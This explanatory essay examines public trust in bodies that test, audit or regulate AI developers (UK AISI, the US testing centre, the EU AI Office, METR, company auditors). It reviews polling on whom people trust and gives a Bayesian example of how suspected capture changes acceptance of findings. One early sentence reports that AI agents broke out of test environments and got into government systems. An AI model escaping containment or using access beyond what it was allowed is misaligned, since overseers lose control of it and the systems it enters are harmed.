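# Public trust in the bodies that oversee AI developers, and how it affects acceptance of their findings

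## Who oversees AI developers, and what it means to trust them

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Oversight bodies are outside organisations that test, audit, investigate or regulate these developers. Some are public and some private, and few have legal powers. Their findings are the conclusions that they publish or that others report. A finding may be reassuring, such as that a new model gives little help to someone planning a cyberattack, or adverse, such as that the model's safeguards fail under pressure.

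Hardly anyone can check such a finding, because repeating a test requires access to the model, often in a form that the public never sees. When the US government's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Some of the models it had evaluated remained unreleased, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A software engineer reading the result therefore has to decide whether to take the tester's word, much like anyone else. That decision became more pressing in 2026, as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of test environments and got into government systems. British MPs concluded in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that these incidents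 had damaged public trust in AI.

### Four kinds of oversight body

Government testers study AI systems on behalf of a state. One example is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Taxpayers fund it, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to the AI minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

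Developers decide what UK AISI gets to see, because no law lets it demand a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, they write, news broke that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. The minister was confident that testing would continue but added that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The MPs on the Commons committee concluded that UK AISI is not a regulator, and that goodwill guarantees neither access before release nor any action when public and company assessments of a system differ. New government plans that October did not change this. Nuala Polo of the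 Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and the US AI Safety Institute before June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and is also publicly funded. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at $15 million, including a government loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

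NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's primary point of contact within the government. Developers give CAISSI access under voluntary agreements, and it has no power to compel anyone. Transformer's reporter wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers is legally required to heed it. CAISSI is also close to politics, since in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

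Regulators, unlike testers, can give orders. The clearest current example is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission that is funded from the EU budget and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission may demand documents from a developer. If the documents fall short, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it may examine the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines, including for refusing an examination, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so the Office has had little time to build a record as an enforcer. Its reach also depends on whether a developer wants European customers.

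Private evaluators have no such powers. METR, a donor-funded non-profit in California, measures what AI systems can do and investigates incidents. It has said that it takes no fee from developers for its evaluations, although it has used their free access and computing credits. Developers can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations altogether, as AP's reporters noted. The Commons committee heard the same complaint, that access is not guaranteed, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If a developer dislikes METR's findings, METR can do little more than publish them.

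Auditors work for the company they examine. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each signatory promises internal controls and a team to run them, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that by December the companies had committed to hiring the auditors before the end of the year. Under this arrangement, the developer pays the auditor, grants it access and decides what to do about its findings.

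Illinois now requires AI safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. But a law can require an audit without giving the auditor any power. The Great American AI Act, a bill that two members of Congress drafted in 2026, would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor but let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

Of these bodies, only the AI Office can force a developer to act. The effect of the others' findings depends on whether developers, ministers, customers or voters act on them.

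### Trust, trustworthiness, credibility and legitimacy

Trust in an oversight body is a person's willingness to rely on it without checking its work. A body is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance because it is competent, honest and concerned for the public. People can trust a body that is bad at its job or fail to trust one that is careful and honest, so more trust is not always an improvement. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites an argument by Busuioc and Maggetti that governments should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with demonstrated trustworthiness, rather than as much trust as possible.

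Flanders and Nungsari also insist on specifying whom people trust, and for what. Trust in technology companies, government regulators, scientific experts and an AI system's competence are different attitudes, and a person may hold one without the others. Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, analyses World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity, so the results don't measure how much the public trusts AI testers, but the warning against treating different kinds of trust as one still applies.

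Credibility is narrower than trust. It is how believable people take a body to be on a particular question. Someone might believe CAISSI about hacking, which it tests for, and pay no attention if it pronounced on chatbots and children's mental health. Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to decide, even when one dislikes the decision. (Political scientists who study courts have a related idea, diffuse support, for loyalty that outlasts an unwelcome ruling.)

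An episode from 2026 shows the difference between credibility and legitimacy. The US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Suppose that the testers had published a finding that Mythos was dangerous. One citizen might find the testers credible but deny that a government office can legitimately take a company's product off the market. Another might think the tests worthless but accept that an elected government may block whatever it considers a threat. A survey question about "trust in AI oversight" would not distinguish between these two views.

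The Commons committee's proposals deliberately separate these roles. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits, with power to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. UK AISI would then mainly need to be believable. The power to restrict AI developers would rest with bodies whose authority comes from law and elections, and people could dispute a ban without questioning the scientists' honesty.

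### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most widely used account of what makes a body seem worth relying on comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". This definition fits AI testing well, since the public can neither monitor nor control it. In their model, three beliefs about the other party increase this willingness, though any of them may be wrong: that it has the skills for the task (ability), that it means well towards the person relying on it (benevolence), and that it keeps to principles that person finds acceptable (integrity).

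Ability is specific to a field of work, and for an AI tester it means being able to draw out the worst a model can do. Outsiders have to judge it by indirect signs, such as whether developers report the tester's discoveries in their own safety documents. Transformer's reporter found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none from CAISI. This doesn't show that CAISI is incompetent, since the same article describes its staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and a small budget may explain much of the difference. Testers also face a limit that hiring better people can't remove. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A check of the final result, such as whether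 the agent booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake along the way.

Trust in a tester's benevolence depends partly on whose interests people think it serves. UK AISI says that it informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". CAISI's official tasks include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Those tasks may reassure an American worried about China, but they give a European reason to question a favourable CAISI assessment of an American model. Britain has commercial hopes too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a domestic AI assurance industry, which the government estimates could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That aim is compatible with concern for the public, though a sceptic could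 cite it as a reason for distrust.

A tester shows integrity by setting its rules beforehand and reporting what it finds, no matter who dislikes the results. CAISSI's recent conduct makes its integrity hard to judge from outside. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, but the centre's official page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. A reader cannot tell from this whether recent American models did well, did badly or went untested.

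Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat the three beliefs as separable, and people who doubt different ones will want different remedies. Extra staff and computers may persuade someone who questions a tester's ability, but they won't persuade someone who thinks the tester answers to the industry. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also predict that integrity should matter most early in a relationship, before the other party has had much chance to show goodwill. Most people have no history with an AI tester, so signs of integrity should carry unusual weight. But this extrapolates from a model of relationships inside organisations, such as those between employees and managers, and a citizen reading about a government laboratory has a much more distant relationship with it.

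The model distinguishes trusting someone from acting on that trust. Under this model, a person relies on someone only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. Two people may trust UK AISI equally but act differently on the same reassuring finding about an AI system, because one would use the system to plan holidays and the other to run a hospital's records.

### Believing, deferring and complying

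Accepting a finding can mean believing it, deferring to it in policy, or complying with it. An adverse finding, for example, might be that a new model can plan and carry out break-ins on company networks. Believing the finding means thinking that the model can do this. Deferring to it in policy means letting it settle what should happen, for instance by supporting a delay to the model's release, perhaps only because the testers know more about it. Complying means acting on the finding, as when the developer holds the model back or a hospital keeps it off its network.

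None of these guarantees the others. A developer facing a fine may comply while disputing the science. A user may be convinced that a system is unsafe and keep using it because it saves an hour a day. Officials may believe their own testers but decide on other grounds, which is one possible reading of the Mythos affair. Developers assured British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, yet the committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet those thresholds. A company can therefore accept all of a tester's measurements and still release the model because it uses a different safety threshold.

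Surveys can measure what people believe and which policies they support, but compliance shows only in conduct, which is harder to observe. For most adverse findings, developers and other organisations must comply, while the public need do little more than form an opinion. But when a finding is reassuring, millions of people act on it whenever they use the product.

"Acceptance" also has a sense that causes confusion. In much of the research on attitudes to technology, it means that people will use an AI system, hand decisions over to it, or think it good for society. A person can accept AI in all those ways and reject everything its overseers report, or the reverse.

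### How a finding reaches the public

Few people read an oversight body's report. Most learn of its findings from the press, a politician's speech or a document by the developer whose system was tested, where the wording can differ from the report's.

UK AISI, for example, wrote a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and he read from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, reports that he quoted the institute's conclusion with its hedge, "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. On the news site bdnews24, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) gives a shorter quotation that omits the uncertainty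 and presents the view as Burnham's own. The government's press release, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, also omits the hedge and quotes him as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The government put the letter, AI Security Institute (2026), online the same afternoon, on a web page that names the sender as the Prime Minister's Office and Burnham.

The press release and bdnews24 left out the hedge, so their version of the warning is stronger than the conclusion Burnham quoted from the letter. If the danger doesn't appear, people who saw only the short quotation may judge UK AISI as if it had expressed more confidence than it did.

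Findings also reach the public through developers. When UK AISI's discoveries appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety documents, the company being tested chooses how to present them and what to put next to them. Other findings never reach the public, so people cannot form a view of them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

All this makes reactions to a finding hard to interpret. A voter who dismisses the warning of 30 November may distrust UK AISI, dislike Burnham, or think that newspapers exaggerate about AI. The voter may also never have heard of the institute.

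## Whom people say they trust to oversee AI

Pollsters have asked about AI oversight for most of a decade, almost always in terms of general categories such as "the federal government" or "independent experts". Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports an early survey, of 2,000 American adults in 2018. More than eight in ten agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Confidence in the institutions that might develop the technology was much lower. Even the most trusted, university researchers and the US military, had the confidence of only about half the public. Later polls have also found strong support for oversight but weaker trust in the bodies that might carry it out.

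### Support for oversight

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports on 2,000 US adults surveyed in March and April 2025 through the panel of RAND, the research organisation where all three authors work. Respondents rated how important it was that a responsible entity, such as the US government or a non-profit, monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10.

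More specific proposals get at least as much support. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults, conducted between 18 and 29 June 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the model Claude Fable 5. Among respondents, 89% agreed that AI companies should have to submit their most powerful models to independent review. The same share wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests, and 81% would let the government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Democrats and Republicans were never more than four points apart. Verasight sells survey services and advertises them with reports like this one, so it has a reason to want a striking headline but no obvious reason to favour one policy.

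It is easy to agree with proposals like these when no drawback is mentioned, so some pollsters have asked about slower AI development as a trade-off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 86% of Americans favour making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% are opposed. Quinnipiac's polling unit worked with the university's computing and business schools, and has no evident stake in the answer. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% want the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities develop more slowly, while 9% prefer faster development with fewer rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American technological competitiveness and so might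 have preferred a less cautious public.

British opinion looks much the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, and *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% consider it important that AI is regulated independently. The same share said companies should hold back AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Parker works for the institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, and her article is an opinion piece that uses the poll to argue for it.

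A slower pace isn't much of a drawback, though, for people who already think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans thought so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Other trade-offs matter more to them. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI governance, specified that the United States would have to give up some control.

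People can also want AI to be overseen without trusting those who would oversee it. The AP-NORC poll found that about eight in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about four in ten trust neither the Republicans nor the Democrats on the issue. In Britain, 84% of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Distrust of companies and ministers may make people more likely to want somebody else to watch them.

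Many people have no settled view on who should oversee AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026. Asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% were unsure or gave no answer. When the same people were asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, only 1% had no answer, and 65% said too little. The share who said too little was 68% in June and July, a change small enough to be chance.

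### Independent experts usually come first

Independent experts tend to be the most trusted group when polls include them as an option. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) has the most detailed figures, from 2,036 interviews conducted between 28 August and 4 September 2025. Of the bodies listed, respondents most trusted independent subject matter experts "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails", with 56% trusting them a lot or somewhat, compared with 50% for technology companies developing AI, 44% for state agencies and 42% for federal agencies. In a separate question, the figure for elected officials in Washington was 35%.

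If we count only people who chose "a lot", experts lead technology companies by just two points, 22% to 20%, so most of their overall lead comes from people who trust them "some". Overall, 51% trusted non-profit organisations, the category that includes METR, one point more than trusted the companies. The survey's margin of error is about two points, so on these figures Americans trusted non-profits and AI developers about equally.

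Experts also had the most even support across parties, from 59% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans and 48% of independents. Federal agencies had the support of 50% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats while a Republican was president. This is consistent with people trusting agencies more when their own party runs them, though one survey can't establish that.

Fathom repeated the exercise in an online survey of 2,036 people from 29 January to 4 February 2026. *AI Governance*, which Fathom published that spring, reports that 71% trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom concludes that the trend behind its hierarchy is strengthening. Experts extended their lead over companies from six points to ten, but the figures for companies and agencies also rose by around ten points within five months. It's hard to think of an event that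 winter that would have raised Americans' trust in both so much. A change in the sample or the questionnaire could produce the same pattern.

Fathom has an interest in the result. It promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI products against safety standards, and its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* draws attention to state legislation that would set up such a system. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate money, which addresses one conflict of interest but not its interest in promoting this policy. The wording of the 2025 survey also helps Fathom's case a little, because the winning option, "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", is hard to dislike.

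Pollsters without that cause have also found experts ahead. In Gallup's survey, 72% said that independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should (people could evidently give more than one answer). When Gallup asked who should make the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own. Many Americans seem to want experts to do the testing and government to help make the rules, a division of labour much like the one the British MPs on the Commons committee proposed.

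Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reported a poll that asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration had 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one under the United Nations, had 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator is a progressive project that also advises on political messaging, so the poll's 66% majority for more regulation is useful to it.

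| Poll | Task in the question | Form of answer | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Ensure proper guardrails | Rate each body | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Ensure guardrails | Trust in each body | 71% | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| Vigers and Lall | Test safety before release | Several answers allowed | 72% | 48% | 37% |
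| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI | Pick three | 48% | 33% (a new agency) | 21% |

### How wording makes the ranking

Experts rank first in every row of the table. Technology companies rank second in both of Fathom's surveys, and the government ranks second in the other two.

Much of the difference between survey results may come from how the surveys let people answer. Someone might trust independent experts a lot, a new federal agency a fair amount, and AI companies somewhat. If a survey asks her to rate each body separately, she counts as trusting all of them. If she has to choose one, she picks the experts, and the companies score lower even though her opinion hasn't changed. Letting people choose three gives a result in between, which depends on what else is on the list. Ratings therefore show how many people find a body tolerable, while forced choices show how many prefer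 it to the other options.

News coverage can confuse the share of people who trust a body with the share who trust it most. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) reported that 55% of Americans trust independent experts "the most", but Fathom's respondents rated each body separately, without having to choose the one they trusted most. (Fathom's own figure was 56%.) Fathom's summary contains a similar error. It reports that only 35% of the public trust "the federal government" to govern AI, but that figure is for elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies, which would presumably oversee AI, were trusted by 42%.

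In RAND's survey, which did not offer experts as an option, Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents had to choose one answer from a list in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked a definite arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, and noticeably fewer chose private firms or the US government.

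Sargent and colleagues treat answering "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that the respondent distrusted everyone on the list, or wanted someone who wasn't on it, such as independent experts or a non-profit. The answers don't distinguish between these groups. The difference matters because a good public information campaign might win these respondents over if most had no opinion, but probably wouldn't if most distrusted every option.

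The bigger difficulty is that the question asked who should manage and operate advanced AI, which is a developer's job, but the paper presents the results as public views on who should *oversee* it. A person could want a consortium of companies and universities to run the most powerful models and a regulator to inspect them, but the question only let them name who should run the models. Sargent and colleagues defend the wording on the grounds that the public finds it easier to think about who runs AI than about governance structures. That may be right, but it means we can learn little from their ranking about whom people trust as testers or auditors.

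The pattern in who chose what does carry over. Sargent and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to people's choices while holding the others constant. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Their odds of choosing the US government were about 12% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. People who worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards American options, whether government or private. So the people who care most about oversight seem less inclined to leave it to companies, though the survey doesn't establish whom they would prefer.

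Support for international bodies varies with how surveys describe them. A "multinational partnership" did well in RAND's survey, but only 21% of Navigator's respondents included an international organisation in their three choices when the example given was a United Nations body. In Fathom's survey, 49% favoured international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most tasks), while 41% preferred that the US keep full control of its own path. RAND's survey team also had some interest in this subject, since Sargent had earlier co-written an assessment of a multinational research organisation for AI.

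Trust in AI companies varies even more between polls. Half of Fathom's respondents trusted them in 2025. In Quinnipiac's poll a year later, only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. The companies may have lost trust during a year of accidents and disputes. People may also distrust billionaire leaders more readily than firms whose products they use every day. The questions differed too, since Quinnipiac asked about trust in general and Fathom asked about guardrails. These polls can't show how much each explanation matters. Doubts about the companies' motives probably play a part, since only 9% of Verasight's respondents saw AI companies' proposals for regulation as genuine attempts to protect the public, and 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

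Even the apparent support for regulation depends on the alternative offered. A survey by Ipsos and Google, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation and using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Innovation was preferred by 58% to 41%. Few people would take "protecting industries" to include independent safety tests, and Google, which develops AI, has a clear interest in the answer. When Gallup asked people to choose between rules and faster AI development, 80% chose rules.

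Answers also depend on how easily respondents can say they don't know. A 50-state American survey in the same Stanford report asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and offered "not sure" as an answer. More than a third chose it, and 41% thought that regulation wouldn't go far enough. In the Annenberg survey, two-thirds said that the government had done too little, and hardly anyone was unsure. The questions also differ in that one is about the future and the other about the past, but some of that two-thirds may not hold their opinion strongly.

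### Comparing countries

International surveys mostly ask about governments. In March and April 2025, Ipsos, a commercial polling company, asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%), followed by Indonesia (76%) and Malaysia (73%). It was 39% in Britain and lowest in the United States, at 31%.

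The non-partisan Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 25 countries that spring. According to Stanford HAI, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Ipsos, polling within a few months of Pew, found that fewer than a third of Americans trusted their government on AI. The two surveys asked about different standards, "responsibly" for Ipsos and "effectively" for Pew, and the pollsters recruit people differently. I'd treat America's low place in the Ipsos ranking as more informative than the exact figure, because everyone in that survey answered the same question.

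Pew also asked about trust in foreign powers to regulate AI effectively. Across its 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Opinion varied within the EU, where Germany and the Netherlands were among the most trusting countries and Greece and Italy among the least. Americans trusted the EU about as much as their own government (43% and 44%). These results are encouraging for the EU's AI Office, but most respondents will have been thinking of the EU as a whole, including their views on its farm and border policies.

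The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when *using* AI, such as protecting personal data and treating people fairly (OECD, 2026). The most common response, given by 35% of people on average, was confidence in none of the six. Only 34% expected agencies to be transparent about how they use AI, and 37% expected humans to keep the final say in critical areas. The survey doesn't measure trust in governments as overseers of AI companies, since a person might want the state to regulate chatbots but not to use one on her benefits claim.

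In the OECD survey, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was the opinion about government most closely associated with optimism about government AI. The OECD, which advises governments on adopting AI, hopes that good regulation and trust in AI will reinforce each other. But the survey can't establish that good regulation increases trust, because it measured opinions at only one point in time. People who think well of their government may simply rate it highly on every question. Across countries, the link between trust and optimism is much weaker, and high-trust countries are not consistently more hopeful about government AI.

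The most careful comparison across countries is a conjoint experiment. Researchers show people pairs of invented options, varying several features of each at random, and ask which option they prefer. The researchers then average over many choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Because each option combines several features, people have to trade them off against each other, but they don't have to explain their reasoning or rank governments against companies directly.

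In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might compare national safety rules developed by governments with international innovation rules developed by companies.

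Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at it 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation across all the pairs. The preference for government over companies was roughly 3 points. Government proposals won about 51 or 52 times in 100, and company proposals won 48 or 49 times.

That slightly understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same kind of author, so the author couldn't affect the choice. Without those pairs, the gap grows from 3 points to about 5, and government proposals are chosen by roughly 53 to 47. The advantage is still small, and it comes only from China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries together, people also had no clear preference when the subject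 was AI in the workplace.

Lundgren and Tallberg, two political scientists at Swedish universities with no evident commercial stake, conclude that citizens want public authority over AI and that American policy in particular does not match what they want. Their evidence is strong that citizens prefer safety to innovation, but much weaker that they prefer governments to companies. The experiment also concerned who writes the rules. Participants were not offered independent experts as an option and did not have to decide whose test results to believe.

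Another result from Lundgren and Tallberg helps explain why polls can find so much support for oversight and so little trust. Before the experiment, they asked people whether AI requires regulation. After accounting for other characteristics, people who trusted their government were as likely to say yes as those who didn't, while people who saw AI as risky were more likely to say yes. If that holds generally, public support for having an oversight body doesn't show that the public will trust its findings.

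### Polls about nobody in particular

None of these polls reports how many people have heard of or trust UK AISI, CAISI, METR or the EU's AI Office. The closest questions are Pew's about the EU and the many about national governments, and both are far too broad to show how people view a single office.

The "independent experts" in a questionnaire are an ideal. They have no funder, no minister to answer to and no past mistakes, and each respondent can imagine whichever experts they like. Real oversight bodies have ties to governments, to AI developers or, like UK AISI, to both. The polls don't show whether trust in UK AISI would be closer to Fathom's figure for experts or to its much lower one for government agencies.

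Verasight's survey included an experiment on how attaching a name to a proposal affects support for it. Verasight asked all respondents about making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, but told only a random half that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing politician. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%. Sanders is far better known and more divisive than any AI tester, so naming CAISSI might have a much smaller effect. It might even have the opposite effect, if people find a specific organization more reassuring than an unnamed group of experts.

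Most respondents may have no opinion of these bodies. A third of Americans in the Annenberg survey couldn't say whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI, and that is a much easier question than whether METR does its job well. A pollster who asked only "How much do you trust METR?" would probably collect guesses based on the name. A more useful survey would ask a random half of the sample whether they had heard of the body, tell them in a sentence who runs and funds it, and then ask how much they trust it. The other half would get the usual question about "independent experts". Comparing the two halves would show how much of the public's trust in experts extends to a real institution.

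## When trust in a body makes people accept its finding

Someone who trusts a tester has more reason to believe its reports. How much more depends on what the report says and what they believed before reading it. An invented example shows how this works. In it, accepting a finding means believing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a new AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and an honest tester examines it. An honest tester flags 90% of dangerous systems as dangerous, along with 10% of safe ones.

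If the reader puts the chance of danger at 20%, then 200 of 1,000 systems like this one would be dangerous and 800 safe. The honest tester would issue reassuring reports on 720 of the safe systems and on 20 dangerous ones that it misses. Only 20 of those 740 reports would be wrong, so a reassuring report should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 3%.

The reader might instead think there is a 50% chance that the tester is captured, meaning that it serves the developer and always reassures the public. This is like having an honest tester assess half of the 1,000 systems and a captured one assess the other half. The honest tester reassures the public about 10 dangerous systems and 360 safe ones. The captured tester reassures the public about all 500 of its systems, 100 of which are dangerous. Of the 870 reassuring reports, 110 concern dangerous systems, so a reassuring report should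 lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous only to about 13%.

A warning is different because only the honest tester issues one. It gives 90 correct warnings and 40 false alarms, so a warning should raise her estimate to 90 in 130, or about 69%. She would reach the same figure if she trusted the tester completely, so suspecting a tester of going easy on developers gives her no reason to doubt it when it criticises one.

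Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by the probability of the report if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. If *c* is the probability that the tester is captured, this ratio for a warning is 0.9(1 − *c*) divided by 0.1(1 − *c*). The *c* cancels, leaving 9 however suspicious the reader is. For a reassuring report, the ratio is *c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) divided by *c* + 0.9(1 − *c*). It is one ninth when *c* is zero and rises towards 1 as *c* increases. At 1, the report would not change the reader's odds.

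A second reader starts out 80% sure that the system is dangerous and, like the first, 50% sure that the tester is captured. A reassuring report lowers her belief in danger only to about 70%, but raises her belief that the tester is captured to about 79%. She expected an honest tester to find danger, so she thinks a reassuring report is more likely to come from a captured one. The first reader, who expected good news, becomes only about 57% sure that the tester is captured.

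| Belief in danger beforehand | View of the tester | Belief after a reassuring report | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Certainly honest | 3% | 69% |
| 20% | 50% likely to be captured | 13% | 69% |
| 80% | Certainly honest | 31% | 97% |
| 80% | 50% likely to be captured | 70% | 97% |

The second reader takes her new suspicion with her. If the same tester then clears another system that she also thought 80% likely to be dangerous, her estimate falls only to about 77%. A run of reassuring reports can therefore leave a worried public nearly as worried as before and much more hostile to the tester, even if every report is correct. One warning would clear the tester's name completely in this example, since a captured tester never warns. (A real captured tester might issue a mild warning now and then for the sake of appearances.)

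The reverse is true for a body that people think is alarmist. Suppose the first reader thinks it 50% likely that the tester always warns. A warning then raises her estimate from 20% to only about 30%, and leaves her 79% sure that the tester is alarmist. If that tester says the system is safe, she should believe it as fully as she would believe a tester she trusted, and her estimate should fall to 3%. So a safety campaigner who clears a model may persuade people whom an industry laboratory couldn't.

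Doubts about competence weaken both reassurances and warnings. If the first reader thinks it 50% likely that the tester is honest but guessing, a reassuring report lowers her estimate to about 10% and a warning raises it to about 37%. Surveys that ask only how much people trust a body can't distinguish this reader from one who suspects capture, even though they would react very differently to a warning.

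The example assumes that readers know the error rates and apply the rule correctly. Few people do these calculations, so experiments are needed to test whether readers behave even roughly this way.

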